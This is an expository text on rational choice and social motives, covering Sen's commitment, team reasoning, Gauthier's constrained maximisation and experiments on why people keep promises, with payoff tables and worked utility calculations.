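People cooperated more when they didn't know the other player's choice than when they knew he had cooperated or knew he had defected. This seems to violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would choose an option whether or not some event has happened, you should also choose it when you don't know. Tversky and Shafir had found the same pattern with money. They asked people to imagine a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Most would play a second time if they had won the first, and most would if they had lost, but most declined if they didn't yet know the result.

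None of the utility functions in our first table can produce this pattern. If cooperating has higher expected utility than defecting when Ruth doesn't know her neighbour's move, it must have higher utility against at least one of the possible moves. So if her utilities are fixed, she can cooperate without knowing the move only if she would also cooperate with a known cooperator or with a known defector. Participants with fixed utilities could therefore have cooperated without knowing the other player's move in at most 3% + 16% = 19% of cases, apart from chance variation, but the actual figure was 37%.

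Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people facing uncertainty often don't think through each possibility in turn. A participant who did would notice that she wanted to defect whether the other player cooperated or defected. If this is right, much of the cooperation in ordinary one-shot experiments, where neither player knows the other's move, reflects incomplete reasoning rather than a value. Roemer's account suggests a more favorable explanation, that people naturally ask what both players should do while the other's move is unknown. They have less reason to ask this once the other player has chosen, because only one decision is left.

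Other researchers have tried to fit the three percentages with new models of probability. Some use mathematics from quantum theory, in which the chance of defecting without knowing the other player's choice doesn't have to lie between the two informed rates. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) starts from the average of the two informed cooperation rates, about 10%, and its model raises this to 35%, close to the observed 37%.

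Nasu and Maruyama argue that ordinary probability is enough to explain the result. Their model lets uninformed participants be unsure whether the other will defect, whereas the usual argument treats each of them as certain one way or the other. It groups participants by how likely they think defection is, and the groups in the middle can defect less often than the groups that are certain. Nasu and Maruyama prove that the model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0% and 100%. This removes the conflict with the laws of probability, but because the model can fit any such result, it gives no reason to expect this one. It also doesn't explain why someone who is unsure what the other will do would cooperate if she would defect in either case.

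Segal and Sobel's theory might supply a reason, because the weight Ruth puts on her neighbour's payoff depends on his strategy and not just on the outcome. Suppose that this weight is 0.2 if he defects, 0.6 if he cooperates, and 0.5 if he is equally likely to do either. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 to her and defecting is worth 1.2. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4.8 and defecting is worth 5. She defects in both cases. Against the even mixture, cooperating is worth 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 and defecting is worth 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25, so she cooperates. The weights rise as his strategy gets nicer to her, as the theory requires. But for this to work, her weight has to be almost as high when he has a half chance of cooperating as when he is certain to cooperate. Treating her uncertainty as if he were tossing a coin is a further assumption.

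Alternatively, we could redescribe the outcomes, as we did with the last mango. Cooperating before you know the other person's choice is an act of trust, and Ruth might value that more than cooperating once she knows what her neighbour has done. If we add a bonus of 2.5 for cooperating without knowing, and nothing for cooperating once she knows, she cooperates when she doesn't know his choice and defects in the two cases where she does. Valuing trust in this way isn't absurd, but we chose the bonus to fit the data, so we need a separate test. We could offer to tell her, for free, what her neighbour has done before she presses a button. If she values trust, she should turn the offer down, because she can't show trust once she knows. If she cooperated because she hadn't thought the problem through, she has no such reason to refuse, and she will defect once she knows his move.

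## The passenger who lowers the blind for a stranger

The motives considered so far for Ruth to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma all involve something she wants, such as her neighbour having money or both of them cooperating. Amartya Sen thought people can also deliberately do something that serves a goal they don't share.

In an example adapted from Amartya Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Ruth is in the window seat of a plane, enjoying the sun. The man in the aisle seat asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. She knows the game and thinks it's a silly waste of time, but she lowers the blind.

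Sen says that the passenger is following a norm of good behaviour, roughly "let others do what they really want", which restrains her pursuit of her own goals. She may also think that she controls the blind only because of where she happens to sit, and that she shouldn't use this advantage without considering what other people want. She isn't pursuing her own comfort, because she loses the sun, or the man's well-being, because she thinks he would be better off reading the news and would gladly lend him her newspaper. Sen also denies that she has adopted the man's goal, or that she aims in general to help people get whatever they are after.

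### Sympathy and commitment

The example builds on a distinction from Sen's earlier essay *Rational Fools* (1977). Sen uses "sympathy" for cases where other people's situation affects your own welfare, such as when news of torture makes you sick. Commitment means that your choices no longer closely follow your own welfare, as when you set out to stop the torture whether or not it makes you suffer.

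Sympathy doesn't have to lead to action, as Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. If Ruth is pleased for her neighbour when somebody else repairs his boat, she feels sympathy without having done anything. Now suppose she could try to repair it herself, with a 60% chance of success, and his delight would add 10 units to her welfare. Her expected gain is 6 units. If the work would lower her welfare by 7 units, and she cares only about her own welfare, she leaves the boat alone. Someone committed to helping might still do the work.

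Sen called action from sympathy egoistic "in an important sense", because the sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain. Peacock argues that such a person need not be aiming at her own welfare, since she may want to help and feel better only as a side effect. We could test Ruth's motive by offering her a pill that would stop her feeling bad about the boat. If she only wanted to feel better, and the pill were less trouble than the repair, she would take it.

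For a similar reason, we can't identify commitment just by asking whether the agent ends up worse off. Ruth may feel slightly pleased with her manners after lowering the blind, perhaps enough to make up for the lost sun. On Peacock's reading of Sen, her action still counts as commitment if the pleasure wasn't her reason for acting.

Economists who treat utility as welfare can easily account for sympathy. Sen's example is Gary Becker, whose utility functions represent both what a person maximises and her self-interest, which other people's lives can affect. Becker's theory can't represent someone who thinks "no matter what happens to me, I must help her". But, as with the soldier who dies to save her comrades, this is a problem only if utility means welfare.

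Sympathy and commitment also explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma differently. If Ruth sympathises with her neighbour, his winnings add to her welfare, and with enough sympathy she is better off cooperating. Binmore would then say that she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. If she cooperates from commitment, she still ranks defecting alone above the other outcomes, but she follows a moral rule instead of her ranking.

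Peacock notes in *Conclusion*, from a book on Sen, that Sen stressed that two players who both follow such a rule satisfy their "true" preferences better than two players who act on those preferences. In Ruth's game, they get $3 each instead of $1. They act as if they ranked mutual cooperation first, although neither does. But a committed player who meets a defector gets nothing, so this advantage doesn't give Ruth a selfish reason to follow the rule on her own.

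Binmore's argument applies to preferences that already include everything that matters to the player. Sen uses "preference" in a narrower sense, in which Ruth can act against her own preferences.

### Can she set her own goals aside?

Sen's claims about commitment became stronger over time. In 1977 he argued that commitment breaks the link between a person's choices and her welfare. By 1985, according to *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005), he also held that a committed person's choices need not reflect her own goals.

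The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes two kinds of commitment. Goal-modifying commitment gives a person new goals, which may have nothing to do with her welfare. If Ruth would sacrifice a lot for her country's independence, we can represent this by giving independence a high utility. Goal-displacing commitment leaves her goals unchanged but makes her set them aside out of regard for somebody else's. Sen thinks the standard theory can't accommodate this second kind, because it explains what a person does by the goals she is trying to achieve.

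Pettit accepts the first kind and rejects the second. Ruth lowers the blind on purpose, which means she is trying to bring something about, and whatever she is trying to bring about is one of her goals. If lowering the blind served none of her goals, the movement of her arm would be more like a twitch than an action. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside Ruth, lowering the blind doesn't express her agency, and if it comes from within her, the commitment hasn't displaced her goals. Cudd tries to save Sen's view by broadening the theory of agency.

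Pettit thinks that rational choice theory can accommodate committed action if we distinguish "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Ruth feels a desire for the sun, and may feel nothing similar about a lowered blind. But she can still want the blind down in the thinner sense of being disposed to bring that about.

Sen replies that a person can limit how single-mindedly she pursues her own goals without devoting herself to other people's. Ruth has accepted a rule that limits how she pursues what she wants, but she still doesn't want the man to play his game. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he adds that people can follow such rules even when their goals already include concern for others.

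This answers anyone who says that Ruth must have made the man's goal her own. It doesn't fully answer Pettit, who can say that her goal was to behave considerately. To see whether this is a goal like her others, we can compare her with an enthusiast who loves doing favours:

| | Ruth's utility | Enthusiast's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, and the blind stays up | 3 | 2 |
| He asks, and she lowers it | 2 | 3 |
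| He asks, and she refuses | 1 | 1 |

Both women lower the blind when he asks. But if they could choose who to sit beside, Ruth would pick someone who planned to sleep, and the enthusiast would pick the man with the game. The enthusiast wants occasions to be considerate, while Ruth would be happy if none arose and might be relieved if the blind jammed before she could lower it.

Sen therefore seems right that considerateness isn't something Ruth is trying to promote. Pettit also seems right, if "goal" is used more widely to cover whatever a person acts for. The table shows that a utility function can represent her either way, so long as the outcomes include whether the man asked. As with the last mango, Sen objects only to reading this "as if" preference as a description of what she is trying to achieve.

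### Hausman's single ranking

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, proposes a way to avoid arguing over the word "preference". Sen wanted economists to recognise several notions of it, but Hausman would keep only one, a ranking that takes everything into account, and study separately what shapes it. Ruth likes the sun, disapproves of the game and accepts a norm about requests. Given all this, she prefers to lower the blind. Her commitment is one of the causes of her preference, so acting on the commitment doesn't mean acting against her preference.

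Commitment still matters, because we need to know why she ranks the options as she does. Suppose the airline announces that passengers in window seats should decide about the blinds for themselves. Ruth may now leave hers up, since the announcement changes what good manners require. Someone who lowered it because she felt sorry for the man would probably still do so. Both made the same first choice, so an economist who wants to predict the second must find out their motives. Hausman agrees with Sen that economists' work suffers when they suppose that a single notion of preference captures everything that influences choice.

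His proposal seems better for decision theory. We can still say that Ruth would enjoy the sun more, or that it would be better for her, without calling either fact a second preference. But an economist who adopts it can no longer infer welfare from choice. When Ruth lowers the blind, he can't conclude that she is better off in the dark. Sen's main worry about theories like Becker's was that they equate what people maximise with their own interest.

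### Acting on a shared goal

The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen differently. He thinks Sen's claim that committed people don't act on their own goals makes sense when the goal belongs to a group. In the same *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, he argues that shared goals can't be reduced to individual ones. If Ruth and her neighbour are building a boat, she can do her part because finishing it is their shared goal. This account fits the blind less well, because Ruth and the man on the plane have no shared project, unless getting through the flight in peace counts as one.

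Team reasoning is a theory in economics of how people might act on shared goals. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does her part in it.

A game where nobody has any reason to cheat shows why this might matter. Ruth and her neighbour have agreed to meet and launch the boat, but they forgot to say where and can't reach each other. There are two slipways. Launching from the north one is worth $10 to each of them, and launching from the south one is worth $5. If they go to different slipways, they can't launch the boat.

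| | Neighbour goes north | Neighbour goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes north | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ruth goes south | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Going north is surprisingly hard to justify by individual reasoning, even though it looks obviously right. If Ruth thinks he will go north with probability q, she should go north when 10q is greater than 5(1 − q), which means when q is above 1/3. To estimate q, she has to guess what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. If each is sure the other will go south, each does best by going south, so both going south is a Nash equilibrium, as is both going north.

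If they ask what they should do together, the problem disappears. Of the four combinations, both going north is best for them, so each goes north.

A less exotic explanation is that Ruth has no idea what her neighbour will do and treats him as equally likely to go either way. Then q is 1/2, which is enough for her to go north. If he expects her to think like this, he goes north too. This explains why real people might meet at the north slipway, but only if at least one of them treats the other as choosing at random. It doesn't show that two people who each know the other is rational have reason to go north.

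### Can new payoffs do the same work?

Making Ruth altruistic doesn't explain the choice, though we can change her utilities as we did in the prisoner's dilemma. If she puts weight a on her neighbour's money, meeting in the north is worth 10(1 + a) to her and meeting in the south is worth 5(1 + a). She still goes north only if q is above 1/3, and both going south is still an equilibrium.

A dislike of inequality doesn't help either. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function that, for two players, is

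u(Ruth) = m − α × max(n − m, 0) − β × max(m − n, 0),

where m is her money, n is her neighbour's, α measures how much she minds having less than he does, and β measures how much she minds having more. Ruth and her neighbour get the same amount in every outcome of this game, so both penalties are always zero and her utility is just her money.

Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, argues that a credible change of payoffs can reproduce the theory of team reasoning, although team-reasoning theorists generally conclude that none can. He constructs one that gives the same recommendations and calls it the theory of participatory motivations, because the people it describes care about which group actions they take part in. He also proves that a large class of payoff changes recommends actions that team reasoning rules out, and he examines three well-known models from that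 literature.

This could work at the slipways if Ruth's utility is 1 whenever she does her part in the best joint action, and 0 otherwise. Going north then gives her utility 1 whatever her neighbour does, so she goes north. If he has the same kind of utility function, they meet.

Ruth's utility depends on who does what, even when the money is the same. If one of them goes north and the other goes south, neither gets anything, but this is worth 1 to Ruth if she is the one who goes north and 0 if her neighbour is. Duijf allows for this by attaching utilities to combinations of actions instead of outcomes. We did something similar when we counted "a boat built together" as different from "a boat built alone".

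Suppose Ruth learns, before setting out, that her neighbour is already at the south slipway and can't leave. The two of them should now meet there, but our function still gives going north the higher utility. We can fix this by recalculating the best joint action from the two combinations still possible, but then "Ruth north, neighbour south" has a utility of 1 before she learns where he is and 0 afterwards. Its utility depends on what else the pair could still do, much as the appeal of a mango depended on the rest of the basket.

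A utility function can represent a team reasoner's choices, but we had to ask what would be best for the group before we could write this one down. Duijf says he doesn't want to make team reasoning superfluous, but his result weakens one argument against explaining social life through the attitudes of individuals. Some philosophers hold that groups must be basic agents of reasoning because nothing else explains how people coordinate on what is best for everyone. If individuals who care about the group actions they take part in would make the same choices, coordination alone can't establish that groups are basic agents.

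### Why Sugden resists

The economist Robert Sugden has a different reason for not writing every social motive into individual payoffs. We can make payoffs fit any behaviour by assuming that the person prefers it, or prefers to obey a norm that requires it, as with the guest who counted fruit. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit*, Sugden (2014) therefore uses payoffs to measure each player's interests, as she judges them, and leaves open whether she acts on them.

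He tests theories of social motives on a trust game. Ruth's neighbour moves first. If he holds on to his money, neither gains anything. If he sends $1 into a venture that Ruth controls, it produces a surplus of $4. She can then keep everything, which leaves her $5 up and him $1 down, or return a share, which leaves them both $2 up. If she cares only about money, she keeps everything, and if he foresees this, he holds on to his money. In practice, some people send money and some return a share.

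With the altruist's utility function, returning is worth 2 + 2a to Ruth and keeping is worth 5 − a, so she returns only if a is above 1, which means she cares more about his money than about her own. With Fehr and Schmidt's function, keeping is worth 5 − 6β, so she returns if β is above 1/2.

Sugden objects that these functions leave out what Ruth's neighbour did. Under them, Ruth would divide the money the same way if a computer had given her the choice, but experiments show that the second player's choice depends on which outcomes the first player gave up. Sugden wants to explain how Ruth could be repaying trust.

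Perhaps Ruth dislikes disappointing someone who expects her to return the money. Sugden answers with a variant in which returning it would benefit her neighbour but leave her worse off than if he had never sent any. He still signals that he expects a return by sending the money, but Ruth could reasonably regard him as a confidence trickster and feel no duty to meet his expectation.

Or perhaps she repays kindness. In the economist Matthew Rabin's model, a player is kind when he gives up some of his own payoff to benefit the other. But if Ruth's neighbour is sure that she will return a share, he expects $2 from sending and nothing from holding. He gives up nothing, so he isn't being kind. Ruth then has no kindness to repay and keeps the money, so in this model trust fails if both people are certain that she will return a share.

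That result depends on how Rabin defines kindness. By Segal and Sobel's measure of niceness, sending is much nicer than holding, because it raises Ruth's best possible payoff from $0 to $5. She could then put more weight on his money when he sends. But the weight would still have to be above 1, which is high for someone who only wants to be fair to him.

Sugden's own explanation is that both players intend to take part in a practice that benefits them both. In his version of team reasoning, members pursue their common interests instead of maximising a common utility function, and they can coordinate by following existing practices. He thinks ordinary trade can work like this. When Ruth buys a loaf, the baker hands it over and she pays, though she could run off with it. She would probably lose more by running than the bread is worth, since the baker might catch her or refuse to serve her again.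 Self-interest is therefore enough to make her pay, but she and the baker may still intend the exchange to benefit them both. We would learn more about her intentions if she were sure she could get away with not paying.

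## Keeping an agreement after the other side has delivered

A customer and a baker exchange money and bread at almost the same moment. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume described a riskier exchange, in which one side must deliver first. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain by harvesting one field together today and the other tomorrow. But once the first farmer's corn has been harvested, he no longer has any reason to help with the second field. The other farmer foresees this and stays at home, so both lose their harvests.

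Suppose Ruth's neighbour helps her today after she promises to help him tomorrow. She is about to move abroad, and nobody else knows about her promise. If both help, each gets a utility of 2/3, and if neither helps, each gets 1/3. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which Ruth moves second. She already has his help, so tomorrow she will choose between helping him, for a utility of 2/3, and not helping him, for a utility of 1.

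If she values keeping agreements, we can represent this by lowering the utility of breaking one. A penalty of more than 1/3 is enough to make her help. But she might help even if she doesn't value keeping agreements. People who can be trusted get more help from others, so perhaps she just follows a rule that benefits her over her life, though following it tomorrow will gain her nothing.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

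The philosopher David Gauthier developed the best-known theory of such a rule. In 1967 he wrote that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) says he was wrong and argues that even an egoist has reason to become someone who accepts such disadvantages. The argument covers anyone who pursues values that don't depend on other people's, so his egoist need not be selfish in the ordinary sense.

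Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, shows that in simple cases Gauthier's definition means that a constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. What she could get by cheating doesn't enter the comparison. If the two farmers had to decide at the same time, and Ruth thought her neighbour would help with probability x, helping would be worth 2x/3 to her. She would get 1/3 if neither helped, so she would help if she thought x was above 1/2.

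Suppose everyone can see what kind of agent everyone else is. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, so she always gets 1/3. A constrained maximiser gets 2/3 when she meets another constrained maximiser and 1/3 otherwise, so she does better if there are any others. Gauthier stresses that this doesn't depend on reputation. The argument applies even to someone who will face only one such choice in her life, provided the other person can tell which kind of agent she is.

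In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he relaxes the assumption that people can read each other perfectly. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she takes him for a cooperator and he cheats her with probability q. Compared with no cooperation, she gains 1/3 from successful cooperation and loses 1/3 if he cheats her, so her expected utility is

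1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he cheats someone, so his expected utility is

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, two cooperators must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as a cooperator is to be cheated by a straightforward maximiser. The ratio must be above 11 if only one person in ten is constrained, and above 2 even if nearly everybody is.

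Ruth's case is simpler, because only she has the chance to take help and not return it. Suppose her neighbour helps her with probability h if she is someone who keeps agreements and k if she isn't. Keeping agreements then gives her 1/3 + h/3, and breaking them gives her 1/3 + 2k/3. She does better by being trustworthy if h is more than twice k.

### Gaps in the argument

Gauthier's formula leaves out one kind of mistake. If Ruth recognises a fellow cooperator who doesn't recognise her, she helps him and he gives her nothing, although neither meant to cheat. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the model. With our utilities, including it makes constraint more attractive, because one of them gets 0 and the other 1, an average of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 each gets if neither helps.

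A more serious problem is that Gauthier treats r as fixed while Ruth decides what kind of person to be. If everyone is making this decision, r depends on their choices, and each has to guess what the others will choose. Suppose p/q is 4, so that constraint pays only if more than a third of people are constrained. Ruth then has no reason to be constrained if she expects everybody else to be a straightforward maximiser, but she does best by being constrained if she expects everybody else to be. Mintoff points out that Gauthier insists on this mutual guessing when people choose actions but ignores it when they choose dispositions. Franssen concludes that the argument works only for one rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers.

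Two constrained maximisers may also fail to cooperate even if they can read each other perfectly. Ruth will cooperate if she expects her neighbour to, and he will if he expects her to. Mintoff notes that these conditions don't determine what either of them will do, because each may be waiting for the other. We could instead define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular.

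The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested identifying these people by what they would do as second movers, after the other person had already cooperated. Hume's example of the farmers suits this test well. When Ruth decides whether to help her neighbour, she doesn't have to guess what he will do, because he already helped in her field yesterday.

Gauthier also doesn't want people to keep every agreement that leaves them better off than no agreement. He thinks they should cooperate only on terms that are at least fair to them, because otherwise greedy people will offer them almost nothing. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses an objection from Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman. Everyone benefits if enough people refuse unfair deals, but each does better by accepting such deals while others do the refusing. In Koons's illustration, with Ruth's payoff first, this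 is another prisoner's dilemma:

| | Neighbour refuses unfair deals | Neighbour accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth refuses unfair deals | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ruth accepts them | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Koons's solution is to refuse to cooperate with people who accept unfair deals, with people who cooperate with them, and so on. If enough people do this, nobody gains by accepting an unfair deal. But Ruth would have to turn away a fair neighbour because he was willing to accept unfair terms from someone else. That may be a good way to deter greed, but it has little to do with valuing agreements.

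### From the disposition to the act

Suppose Gauthier is right that Ruth gains by being someone who keeps agreements. She can accept this and still ask why she should help tomorrow, when she already has everything she could gain by being that kind of person.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a well-known example of the gap. A robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make his actions under its influence rational. Gauthier disagrees about cases like Ruth's. He thinks that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics have also asked how an agent who cares only about results could bind her own later choices. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) calls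 this the most sceptically received part of Gauthier's programme and says he never specified a mechanism.

Edward McClennen offered an alternative in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three ways of dealing with a plan one will later be tempted to abandon. A myopic Ruth sincerely promises to help, then changes her mind in the morning. A sophisticated Ruth foresees this and, if she is honest, tells her neighbour not to count on her, so each harvests alone. A resolute Ruth adopts the plan "help if he helps me" because it is the best plan they can both rely on, and then carries it out. She doesn't need a drug or a change of character. She knows she could stay at home, but she treats the question as already settled.

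McClennen's proposal, like the parent's refusal to toss the coin again, requires rejecting the principle that only what can still happen matters. It explains well how people carry out long projects, which they would never finish if they reconsidered them every morning. But by the time Ruth has to help her neighbour, her plan has already got her his help. If he can't tell whether she is resolute, she does better still by letting him think she is and then staying at home. So resolute choice, like constrained maximisation, is best for her only if he can tell to some extent what she intends to do.

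Resolute Ruth may value keeping to her plans. If she ranks helping above staying at home when the morning comes, a utility function can represent this by distinguishing "stays at home" from "stays at home after agreeing to help". On Gauthier's account, she doesn't rank helping higher. He describes morality as a constraint that comes between an agent's evaluation of her options and her choice, and leaves the values of those options unchanged. Constrained Ruth still gives staying at home more utility, but she doesn't choose by utility alone.

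MacIntosh argues that it can be rational for an agent to change her aim if doing so advances the original one. Ruth might start out wanting only good harvests, see that people who care about keeping their word get better ones, and come to care about keeping hers. She would then help because she valued keeping her word, though she had acquired this value to get better harvests.

### Can the neighbour tell?

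Binmore thinks that all such arguments commit what he calls the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He says that Charles Darwin considered at length the idea that people's expressions reliably reveal what they will do, and rejected it. Gauthier revived the idea in *Morals by Agreement*, as did the economist Robert Frank in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Binmore replies that newspapers report countless cases of successful deceit.

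We can use research on lie detection to check roughly whether people read each other well enough. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies in which people judged whether someone was lying. On average, the judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies. If Ruth's neighbour judges promises this well, and helps her whenever he believes her promise, then h is 0.61 and k is 0.53. Ruth would do better by being trustworthy only if h were more than twice k, so she does better as a liar.

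These figures aren't conclusive, since the judges were mostly watching strangers who had little at stake. A neighbour who has known Ruth for twenty years may read her much better. But he will also know how she has treated people in the past, which makes a good reputation useful to her, so we no longer need Gauthier's theory to explain her honesty.

Gauthier expected cooperators to get better at identifying one another because they have so much to gain from it, but cheats have just as much to gain from getting better at looking honest. He granted that pretending to be a cooperator may sometimes be the best policy, and answered that the pretence will often fail or be too much of a strain. Whether it does depends on the people involved, so his answer can't show that rational agents in general should keep their agreements.

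Binmore would explain Ruth's help the same way he explains cooperation in experiments. She may help tomorrow out of a habit that served her well in the village, not having noticed that it will stop serving her once she moves away.

### A value or a decision rule?

The LessWrong post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests that many apparent moral values are really decision rules that natural selection has preserved. It starts from another of Parfit's cases. You are dying in the desert, and Omega, a being that predicts your behaviour perfectly, will rescue you only if it predicts that you will pay it one cent afterwards. Paying gains you nothing once you are safe, but only people who would pay are rescued.

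A survivor might pay because she values Omega's having the cent, or because she cares only about herself but follows a rule that helps people survive situations like this. The post favours the second explanation because it assumes less. It then extends the idea to parents, with natural selection in Omega's role. Parents who didn't look after their children left few descendants, so we should expect today's parents to follow rules that benefit children, whether or not they value their children's welfare. Similarly, two prisoners who refuse to betray each other might each care only about their own sentence.

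The post borrows part of its explanation from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher thinks a choice can be a means to a goal without causing it. Paying Omega doesn't cause the rescue, which has already happened, but only someone who would pay gets rescued. He suggests that we experience some of these non-causal links as moral intuitions. This would explain why people may feel strongly that they ought to do something even when they can't name any good consequence of doing it.

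A reply to the post argues that selection changed what people want but not how they decide. It gave them a dislike of breaking promises, along with faces and voices that make lying difficult. When a hitchhiker promises an ordinary driver money, the driver judges that she means it. The hitchhiker later pays because breaking her promise would bother her more than losing the money. Parents, likewise, simply care about their children. On this view, standard expected utility theory can explain all the examples without a new decision rule.

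This seems the better explanation of promises between people, though it doesn't quite cover the original case, in which the hitchhiker and Omega never speak. To explain that case, we would have to assume that she values repaying those who help her. That is much less strange than caring how much money Omega has, so the argument from fewer assumptions is much weaker. The post also doesn't state a complete decision rule, so we can't yet say what it predicts in a new case.

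The comparison with natural selection is also weaker than it looks. Omega rescues someone because of what that person will do, but a parent is alive because of what her own parents did, whether or not she neglects her children. And while nobody can fool Omega, selection can favour someone who fools the driver and keeps the money.

Even if selection produced Ruth's tendency to keep promises, she could still value keeping them. People evolved to like sugar because their ancestors needed calories, but they like it for its taste. To find out what Ruth values now, we have to look at what she does when following a useful rule would mean breaking her word.

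### Separating the two

The post calls its two explanations observationally equivalent. They are equivalent for a single payment in the desert, but other choices could distinguish them.

Koons remarks that a large penalty in the utility function for deliberate violations can only approximate a constraint. We could look for the difference by making it more attractive for Ruth to stay at home. If breaking her promise lowers her utility by 1/2 and staying at home is otherwise worth 1, she helps, since 1 − 1/2 is less than the 2/3 she gets from helping. If an unexpected offer of work makes the free day worth 1.3, she stays at home. A strict rule would make her help in both cases. But this test doesn't always separate a rule from a value, because a rule could contain an exception for promises that are very burdensome to keep, and some people treat promises as absolute because that is what they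 value.

We learn more by asking whether Ruth would choose training that left her looking exactly as honest as before but let her break promises without hesitation or remorse. If she wants only good harvests and keeps agreements only as a means to them, she should accept, because she would get the same help as before and could stop returning it. If she values keeping her word, she should refuse, just as someone who loves his sister would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to whether she lived. With the penalty of 1/2, the training would lead to outcomes worth 1/2 by her current values, compared with the 2/3 she could get by refusing.

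This test also distinguishes Gauthier's Ruth from MacIntosh's. Gauthier's Ruth still has her original values, so she would accept the training if it worked. MacIntosh's Ruth began with the same values but now cares about keeping her word, so she would refuse.

### Promises in the laboratory

Several experimenters have tried to find out why people keep promises to strangers they won't meet again. One explanation is guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expected. A guilt-averse person's utility therefore depends on what she thinks others expect as well as on who gets what. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti worked out a theory of games with such preferences in 1989.

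Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested guilt aversion in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). Player A can end the game, with $5 for each player, or let player B decide. B can then keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 with probability 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B refused to roll or rolled an unlucky number.

Suppose Ruth is player B and thinks her neighbour, player A, expects her to roll with probability t. He then expects 10t dollars on average. If she keeps the $14, he gets 10t dollars less than he expected. If each dollar of his disappointment lowers her utility by g units, her utility is 14 − 10gt if she keeps the money and 10 if she rolls, so she rolls if gt is above 0.4. With g at 0.5, she rolls if t is above 0.8. A promise could raise t from 0.5 to 0.9 and change her choice, even though she doesn't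 care about promises themselves.

In the experiment, 44% of B players chose to roll when nobody could send messages, and 67% did when B could write to A before the game. The share of A players who let B decide rose from 56% to 74%, and the share of pairs in which A let B decide and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Many of the messages contained promises. B players who rolled also tended to think that A expected them to, as guilt aversion predicts.

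However, a promise raises the other person's expectations and also means that the promiser will break her word if she doesn't deliver. Charness and Dufwenberg's results are consistent with a dislike of either disappointing others or breaking one's word. People's beliefs might also result from their choices rather than cause them, since those who intend to share may assume that everyone expects sharing.

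Christoph Vanberg separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of participants exchanged messages before learning which of them would make the decision, and many promised each other to roll. The computer then gave half of them new partners. Only the deciders learned of the switch, and they could read the messages their new partners had received. So Ruth might have a new partner who expected her to roll because his first partner had promised to. If she only disliked disappointing people, the switch should make no difference, but if she cared about keeping her own word, she should roll more often when paired with the person she had given it to.

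About 73% of the deciders who had made a promise and kept the same partner rolled. About 54% rolled when they had a new partner who had received a promise from somebody else. The two groups had similar beliefs about what their partners expected, so guilt aversion can't easily explain the gap. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their promises. Still, more than half of the deciders with a new partner gave up money for someone they had promised nothing.

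Other researchers then asked whether expectations matter at all. In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), before participants decided how much to give, Tore Ellingsen and colleagues told them what their partners actually expected. If people wanted to avoid disappointing their partners, they should have given more to those who expected more, but the correlation between expectations and giving was close to zero. In *Surprising Gifts* (2015), Kiryl Khalmetski, Axel Ockenfels and Peter Werner found that a weak overall correlation can hide differences between people. Some gave more to recipients who expected a lot, while others gave them less, as they would if they enjoyed exceeding expectations.

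In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied the reliability of the device that allowed promisers to deliver, which changed how much their partners could expect. Promisers kept their word more often when expectations were higher. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that people care about someone's expectations only if they have made that person a promise. This would reconcile their result with Vanberg's and with Ellingsen's, whose participants had promised nothing.

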